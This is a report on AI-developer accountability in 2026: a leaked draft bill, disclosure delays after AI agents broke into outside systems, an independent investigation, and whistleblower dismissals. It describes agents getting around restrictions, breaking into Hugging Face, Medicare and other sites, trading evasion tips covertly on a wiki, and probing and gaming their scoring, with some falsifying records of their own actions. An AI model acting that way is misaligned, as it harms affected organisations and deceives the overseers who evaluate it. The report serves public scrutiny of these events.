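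Private lobbying is legal and common. Anthropic had done it in 2025, when it urged members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). The accusation in 2026 was that the company's private statements no longer matched its public ones. In June it had called on Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic had always allowed for an exception if the federal law was strong enough, so its draft would contradict this position only if it was too weak. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* went too far in concluding that the draft did contradict it.

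Alex Bores, a New York politician who sponsored the state's AI safety law, pointed out that Anthropic's June framework accepted federal rules overriding state law only if they were at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures. The framework would have let governments block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The draft bill also required the risk to be imminent, which is harder to prove, so on this point at least it fell short of Anthropic's condition.

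Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law. He was angriest about a clause that seemed intended to stop states from suspending dangerous models. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, noticed that the clause wasn't connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so states would have kept that power under the bill as written. Like Calvin, though, he could see little reason for the clause unless its drafters meant to take that power away.

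Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before the House. He also saw a possible reason to limit the government's emergency powers, which a president could use against a company he disliked. Anthropic had cause to worry about this. According to CNA, the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

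Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied publicly, and thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him. He said the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices that wanted to see its June proposals written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He defended the draft's thresholds as the same ones California uses. But California uses them to define which risks developers must assess, while the draft used them to limit when the government could stop a model. Cimino also mentioned provisions that went further, such as letting a court halt a model's use inside the company.

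Dario Amodei promised to revise the clauses on state law so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. According to Wiblin, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication. Wiblin thought the disagreement was about substance. The promised changes, as he understood them, still would not let a state itself halt a model.

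This is at most borderline misconduct. Critics identified no law that Anthropic broke, and the text was only an opening draft. But Anthropic was asking lawmakers for a bill that failed at least part of a test the company had set in public, and nobody outside those offices could point this out until somebody leaked the text.

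## Who disclosed the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, and how late?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organisations' computer systems, mostly during testing or training. OpenAI said that no human had directed its agents to do this, and no evidence to the contrary has emerged. California's lawsuit may settle whether OpenAI took enough care over its tests. This section covers how long each developer took to tell the affected organisations and the public once it knew.

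We can't tell from the detection lag alone whether a developer concealed a break-in, because the lag includes the time before the developer knew about it. Only the days after the developer found out could count as concealment, although a long delay before then could still mean that it wasn't watching its agents closely enough.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people upload. On 16 July 2026, it announced in *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort real alarms from noise, had caught the intrusion earlier that week.

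Staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the safety filters blocked the attack data, so they ran a freely downloadable model on their own machines. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. It wrongly suspected either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or an unrestricted downloadable one.

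Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) is the source for the contact on 17 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but the leaders in charge don't grasp what the agents have been doing |
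| 11 to 13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An internal alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role publicly |

The message of 17 July is good evidence that the people handling the matter at OpenAI did not yet know. When OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility, it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That fits the alert of 19 July but does not explain how OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI staff explained this on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. According to Willison's (2026) summary of the talk, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI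 asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. So Hugging Face noticed the break-in, disclosed it and supplied the clue that identified the culprit.

OpenAI disclosed this break-in within about a day of finding the link, but its earlier inaction is harder to excuse. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). It said that the team that saw the agents get out in late May and the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not have the same information. In a heading in its technical report, OpenAI stated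 that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It had left those safeguards off during the test to measure what the models could do.

Once OpenAI knew that agents had reached the internet, it had a reason to check where they had gone, even if it didn't know that they had harmed anyone. By then, some of them were on a German website.

### The German wiki

Reuters revealed on Friday 4 September 2026 that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits in May and June to DseWiki, a German-language programming site that anyone can edit. The agents had used its pages to trade advice on finishing their tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing.

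Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader who now does AI research, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for traces of misbehaving agents. They gave their report to Reuters before publication. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had said at Black Hat that since May its agents had been leaving each other messages in places they shouldn't, so outsiders may have known what to look for.

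The researchers had to infer where the edits came from. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* lists their evidence. About half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Neither fact proves much alone, because anyone can pick a username and Microsoft has many customers. OpenAI employees had also visited the site after the activity, which supports the attribution and suggests that OpenAI knew about the edits.

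Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before and kept it quiet while executives dealt with Hugging Face, according to La Nación's Spanish version of the report, *Agentes de IA de OpenAI secuestraron un sitio web alemán*. Four people said that attempts to investigate the wider pattern had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers.

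OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It said it could not respond to the findings because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report. Yet it also said the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and, citing its own analysis, rejected one expert's description of the episode as a hacking attempt. OpenAI must have known about the incident to have analysed it, so this comes close to an admission. It doesn't establish when OpenAI found out, or whether anyone blocked an inquiry.

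A moderator of a German wiki that OpenAI agents were editing started deleting their pages in June, and the agents responded by making backups. Whoever ran the site could see that something was wrong but apparently did not know, or did not say publicly, whose agents were making the edits. The link to OpenAI did not become known outside the company until late August. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, incorrectly described the edits themselves as undetected until then.

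### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened files that were not public. It was already early on 19 June in Australia, and the dates that follow are Australian. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the portal held only aggregate figures and no patient records. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to such records.

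The public heard about the Medicare breach on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to reporters in New York, where it was still the 23rd. By then 97 days had passed. Almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages show how most of that time was spent. The government tabled them in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* goes through them day by day.

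OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it took at most 54 days to notice. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days after noticing. The government told the public 14 days after that.

Albanese blamed OpenAI. "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," he said, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He has a strong case about the 29-day delay. OpenAI made matters worse by emailing its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, when it had staff in Australia who could have phoned the agency. The email stated plainly that an OpenAI model had found a way in, and it offered a briefing and evidence, but nobody at the agency noticed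 it for almost 36 hours.

The government caused the last two weeks of the delay. Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm the weakness and shut the portal, and it rated the incident as low impact. On the 18th, a ministerial staffer worried that OpenAI might announce the breach itself, and the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would ask the company to agree to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Prime Minister Albanese's office learned of the breach on the 19th. Albanese accepted that an investigation should examine why the government's systems had missed the break-in.

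OpenAI deserves credit for finding the incident in its own files and reporting it, though late. Services Australia had missed it for 83 days and might never have noticed it, and there is no sign that a reporter or researcher was investigating. The 29-day delay was concealment, and therefore misconduct, if OpenAI's staff had finished checking and were waiting for a better moment to report it, but only slow work if they were still checking a difficult finding. OpenAI hasn't published a day-by-day account that would show which it was.

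### Wikimedia and other government sites

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, reported on 5 October that agents it traced to OpenAI had also been active on its sites (Januschewsky, 2026, *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*). Watson's *KI-Agenten attackierten heimlich Wikipedia* summarises the findings. The agents sent millions of automated requests, tried to edit pages without permission and tried unsuccessfully to take over a shared notebook tool. Wikimedia found no evidence that they had broken into its systems or stolen data, and no article that ordinary readers see had changed. The activity took up staff time and overloaded servers. The foundation linked the traffic to a partial outage of one of its services in May, so the public learned a likely cause at least four months after the outage.

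Automated programs account for 65 percent of Wikimedia's traffic, so the agents could easily blend in. Hugging Face took days at most to detect its intruder. Taking credentials sets off alarms that a flood of requests for public data does not, so the difference in detection time doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in skill.

In September, OpenAI acknowledged "activity involving several Australian government websites and services", not only the Medicare portal, but it left the announcement to the Australian government. Late that month, OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported.

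### Tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April. Meta disclosed its own test incident on 5 August. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face case prompted both companies to review their logs, or convinced them that someone else might find the incidents first.

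Google waited longer to acknowledge its model's break-ins. During a security test in May, one of its Gemini models entered the systems of three real companies, according to a report on Medicare by the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. Google confirmed this in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

| Break-in or misuse | First published by | Detection lag | Known to the developer before that for | Admission lag |
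|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Affected organisation | 5 days | Not at all | 5 days |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Reporters, from outside researchers | 96 to 126 days | Weeks (alleged) | Same day, in part |
| OpenAI: Medicare | Affected government | 97 days | At least 43 days | Same day |
| OpenAI: Wikimedia | Affected organisation | At least 127 days | Unknown | None known |
| Anthropic: three organisations | The developer | 91 to 120 days | Unknown | Same day |
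| Google: three companies | Reporters | 3 to 5 months | Unknown | Unclear, by late September |

The range for Anthropic counts from its earliest break-in, in April. By that measure, its voluntary disclosure was hardly faster than the exposures by outsiders. But the public did not have to depend on a leak, and the admission lag was zero. Hugging Face is the exception in the table because it detected the intruder during the break-in and had no reason to protect whoever had sent it.

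The time between exposure and correction means little here, because most of the agents' activity had ended before anyone published anything about it. OpenAI began stopping the tests behind the Hugging Face attack on 19 July, three days after the exposure, but it did so in response to its own alert.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study how AI models behave, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Two people from METR and one from Redwood had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

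The investigators originally planned to spend two days reviewing about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their drafts, they pointed out what this selection could miss. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they eventually received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

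METR and Redwood reported that roughly 1,200 agents had used the forbidden message board and that about 700 of them went on to take part in the break-in. They also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to get the solutions to a test, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could make their results look legitimate, and some had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. This is more worrying than a search for answers because the agents were trying to fool their examiners. In its post of 26 August, OpenAI also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scoring, but it still lists the search for solutions online as a primary driver.

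The investigators, METR and Redwood, could say almost nothing about how OpenAI had handled the matter. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings of late May and the week after 13 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The dates on which OpenAI says it noticed each warning are therefore supported only by its own account, except for those that Hugging Face can confirm.

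According to The Decoder, METR thinks an independent investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. METR got the interviews and most of the transcripts. It could use GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that accounted for about 5 percent of the agents, but not the internal model behind the rest, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

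OpenAI could also remove anything that wasn't public. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report marks a gap. One of these gaps concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the investigators' private report had more than 100.

There was too much text for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One copy described another agent's plainly deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious. METR said it had caught no outright lies but could not be sure it would have noticed any.

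METR also admitted that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in had influenced its judgment during editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A critic of the arrangement argued that investigators should instead have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US agency investigating plane crashes has, by law if necessary. METR would presumably reply that no such law existed in August, and that it learned a great deal from OpenAI's cooperation. But access by invitation depends on the people who arrange it, and OpenAI has since dismissed the employee who was METR's contact.

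### Why did the companies wait?

The reason OpenAI gave most often was that it was still investigating. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding details, and that Greg Brockman had avoided journalists' questions the day before. A spokesperson promised a technical report once the review was complete, and OpenAI published it 33 days later. Hugging Face had published its own detailed account four weeks earlier, on 29 July, with technical evidence that Forlini found missing from OpenAI's report. OpenAI's report also omitted the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents.

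On 28 July OpenAI released some findings. It said that the agents had used accounts at four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests, and that it was notifying the owners. It also said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The Medicare breach was on file by two weeks later, so that statement may well have been accurate at the time.

The full report of 26 August is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI had known about Medicare for at least two weeks and, if Reuters's sources are right, about the German wiki too. OpenAI said it left the wiki out because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face, the subject of the report. That is a fair reason, but OpenAI could have published a separate notice. Nothing it had published would have corrected a reader who mistook the report for a full account of what the agents had done that summer.

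Security researchers have good reason not to announce a weakness before the owner has fixed it, because criminals could use it. That could justify OpenAI's silence towards the public between 10 September and the day the Medicare portal went offline, but it can't justify waiting to tell the owner, who has to fix the weakness.

In mid-September, when OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, it said it would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those that needed a minor investigation within 12. Counted from 12 August, the longer deadline would have passed on 28 August, almost two weeks before the email to Services Australia. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so it also decides when the count begins.

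### The Australian inquiry and duties to report

An Australian inquiry later questioned OpenAI about its agents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted its initial responses "fell short". The admission goes further than OpenAI's September statement, which described what its models had done and what they had not reached but did not mention the delay.

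Existing law had given OpenAI little reason to disclose quickly. Services Australia wrote in a briefing for its minister that the breach had no regulatory implications. KQED found that California's Senate Bill 53 did not require the July break-in to be reported. If a 15-day limit like the one in that act had applied to the Medicare breach, it would have expired on 27 August. Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blamed, which it never meant to release, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A reporting duty limited to released products would miss much of what happened in 2026, because the agents did the damage before they were released.

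Australia set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by government agencies, and plans an AI safety law for 2027. Parliament has already published the agency's side, including the minute someone opened OpenAI's email. The public record of OpenAI's side is still a single entry, dated no later than 12 August. OpenAI's internal messages from the four weeks after that entry would show who wanted to wait and why, but a parliament can't table a company's messages as easily as its own government's.

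## What happened to staff who spoke up, and what protects them?

Most of what the public knows about decisions inside OpenAI comes from its staff. Several employees lost their jobs after raising concerns, though OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. Outsiders have few ways to check this, because companies seldom explain dismissals and the laws that protect AI staff are new and narrow.

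### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the OpenAI researcher who warned the board that foreign spies could steal the company's technology, set out his concerns in a 2023 memo. The memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to three people quoted in a Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026.

Aschenbrenner gave his account in a June 2024 podcast interview, which Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises. He said that colleagues and some leaders had mostly found the memo helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, apparently the intrusion that the *New York Times* eventually revealed, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He said that the company's leaders were very unhappy about this and that HR gave him a formal warning.

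OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. By his account, the immediate cause was that he had shared a document on safety and security measures with outside researchers. He said such sharing was normal at OpenAI at the time and that he had removed anything sensitive. The company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, but he pointed out that OpenAI had already published a similar timeline. He also said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the security memo.

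OpenAI has said much less. According to the first reports, summarised in Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks after an internal investigation. The reports didn't specify what the two had allegedly leaked. OpenAI later told the *Times* that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure.

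In both accounts, OpenAI objected to information Aschenbrenner had shared, but the accounts contradict each other on the memo. Sharing the memo with the board is hard to call a leak, because a board is supposed to oversee the company. A written HR warning that gave the memo as its reason would support much of his story, but neither side has published one. Internal politics may also have played a part. After the board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who did not sign a letter calling for Altman's return, and he said a company lawyer had asked whether he was loyal to OpenAI.

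### Years of warnings about security

Five people told Reuters that other employees besides Aschenbrenner had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, or closed environments, where researchers test new models.

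OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository doesn't hold the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. This doesn't contradict the complaint that it didn't review them regularly before. OpenAI also told Reuters that the 2023 hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. This appears to be its first public confirmation of that intrusion, 28 months after the *Times* reported it.

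In 2026 some of the warnings proved justified. In July, researchers at Hacktron AI, a security company, broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI had begun to respond by then. One person said an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August, more than three and a half years after the first warnings.

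The Reuters report doesn't identify a broken promise or a misleading claim, so it gives no grounds for describing the weak security as misconduct. But for years staff had told the people in charge about a serious problem, through the channels a company would want them to use, with little apparent effect.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The named signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and Neel Nanda, who had signed a secret exit agreement at Anthropic.

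The letter's signers complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing their concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report violations of the law, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not illegal. The letter therefore asked AI companies for four commitments.

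| Request | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested equity | Mostly met at OpenAI and Anthropic, except for some mutual agreements |
| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Partly met: California requires an anonymous internal channel, but no independent organisation has to be involved |
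| Freedom to raise concerns with those bodies and the public, provided trade secrets stay protected | OpenAI says it allows this, but staff it dismissed in 2026 dispute it |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Not met, as far as is publicly known |

The letter probably did little to cause the first change, since OpenAI had released most former employees before the letter appeared, and the second change came from a law.

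The fourth request was bound to be the hardest to win. An employee who decides alone that every other route has failed could publish details that help a competitor or a foreign government, the danger Aschenbrenner had warned about. The signers partly answered this objection by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, if one exists. They didn't say who should judge whether that process had failed.

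### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, like Aschenbrenner, worked on safety at OpenAI and lost their jobs after an investigation into how they had handled information. All three had been outspoken. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In the summer of 2026 they worried that new designs would let models reason while writing much less down. Balesni drafted a proposal that companies agree not to build such models and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in and had complained internally that METR might not get enough access. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to slow the pace of AI development.

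On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times, security staff called the three researchers, among others, to meetings and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on METR's inquiry, and wanted to see his messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set these chats to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 PM, and fired them.

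Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. The three say they have never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked secrets | He had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it |
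| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it |

In a post on 8 October, quoted by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. He and Balesni later told the *Journal* that the company's leaders had cited their disappearing messages. The two accounts are compatible, since deleting messages is part of how someone communicates. An OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

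Wang's case is the most puzzling. In a post on X, the Financial Express's main source for her account, she said that the executive's inbox had merged with hers in her phone's mail app, and that she had opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

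### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees on 8 October. They denied being The Information's source and said they had acted within the company's norms. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside experts. They also asked for written rules for contact with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi).

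OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It gave no details and said it generally kept employment matters private. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. It also agreed with the letter on monitoring and outside assessors, and praised the three for their willingness to speak up.

OpenAI was already alleging a pattern of misconduct on 1 October, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). This suggests that the company did not come up with the wider breach only after the letter had embarrassed it. A week later, it told Fortune that there had been a number of violations, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The allegation has been fairly consistent,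 but OpenAI has never made it specific enough for anyone to test.

OpenAI's agreement with the letter is not strong evidence either because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, the company would have expressed support for these proposals whether or not it was sincere. Better evidence would be clear rules for staff who work with outside evaluators, and researchers who follow those rules without harm to their careers.

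### What would settle the dispute?

Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three after an internal investigation, that all of them had raised safety concerns, or that Korbak and Balesni had used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. Wang agrees that she opened an email meant for an executive. The two sides disagree about whether any of the three mishandled sensitive information, whether the rules were clear, and whether OpenAI would have fired them if they had been less outspoken. Balesni believes they lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*.

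Several records could help to decide this:

- **The rules in force that summer.** OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the letter says that staff were still working out procedures during the Hugging Face inquiry. Dated copies would show who is right.
- **Balesni's permission.** If OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, there should be a record of its terms, and of the version of the proposal he sent.
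- **The treatment of other employees.** OpenAI questioned more people than it fired. If some of them had also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, the company would need another explanation for firing these three.
- **Messages among the executives who made the decision.** These might show when they first considered dismissing the three, and why.

The deleted Signal messages are probably lost, so neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to prove whether there was a leak.

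The dismissal of three outspoken people on the same day is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. Researchers who work closely with outside evaluators are more likely than their colleagues to hold the views these three expressed, and they are also the first people a leak investigation would examine. This explains Wang's dismissal less well, because the reason she says OpenAI gave her had nothing to do with outsiders.

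There is also some evidence that OpenAI tolerated dissent. Korbak had once posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang's petition had 1,386 signatures, which she guessed was 8 to 10 percent of the staff at frontier AI developers. But OpenAI could have tolerated public criticism for months and still punished these three for something that mattered more to it, such as helping outsiders examine the company. Both the retaliation and the mishandling of information remain allegations.

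Whatever the reason for the firings, they may discourage others from speaking up. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 31 October 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had written to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers, but their letter has no legal force.

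### What California protects

California's Senate Bill 53 has included whistleblower protections since January 2026. Whether they apply depends on who speaks, about what and to whom.

The act protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni would probably qualify. Wang's position is less certain because she managed programmes on the safety team. An engineer in another department who noticed a danger might not qualify, and a contractor would not.

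To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve anything illegal, so the act addresses part of the complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter. But the danger must meet the act's high threshold for a catastrophe, and a general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor might be too vague.

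The act covers disclosures to California's attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover disclosures to reporters or external evaluators such as METR.

A developer may not retaliate against a protected employee, or use a policy or contract to prevent a protected disclosure. An exit agreement that barred a safety researcher from writing to the attorney general about a catastrophic risk would therefore be unlawful.

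Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to their officers and directors. A warning like Aschenbrenner's could then reach the board without his name on it. But directors already knew about OpenAI's weak security, and by the employees' account, their knowledge changed little for years.

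The act also makes it easier to prove retaliation. An employee who sues need only show that a protected disclosure was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees when the company had more than one motive. If Balesni's warnings to a board member and an executive counted as protected, OpenAI would have to show that it would have fired him over the alleged breach alone. But if he had lost his job only for his messages to Greenblatt, the act would not protect him, even if every message had been about safety.

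The burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company notices this. SB 53 may also not have covered her concerns, since a product can harm children without threatening a catastrophe. An older California law protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to the authorities or a superior, but it wouldn't cover reports about a launch that was dangerous but legal.

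### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people and more kinds of danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a danger the bill covers.

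A "security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology. Aschenbrenner's memo fits this definition almost exactly. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law related to AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second part would cover a lawful but dangerous practice, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. But the employee would need to reasonably believe that the company's response was inadequate, which people could dispute in almost any case.

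The bill would protect reports to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people with authority inside the company. Like SB 53, it would not cover reports to journalists or external evaluators. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to make staff waive these rights.

None of this is law yet. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

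### The European rules

The European Union protects whistleblowers through a general directive from 2019, which has applied to breaches of its AI Act since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for reporting suspected breaches anonymously.

The directive defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules. So an employee could report a company that followed the wording of the AI Act while undermining its aims, but not a danger that the act doesn't address. If a whistleblower suffers harm such as dismissal, the employer has to prove it had other grounds.

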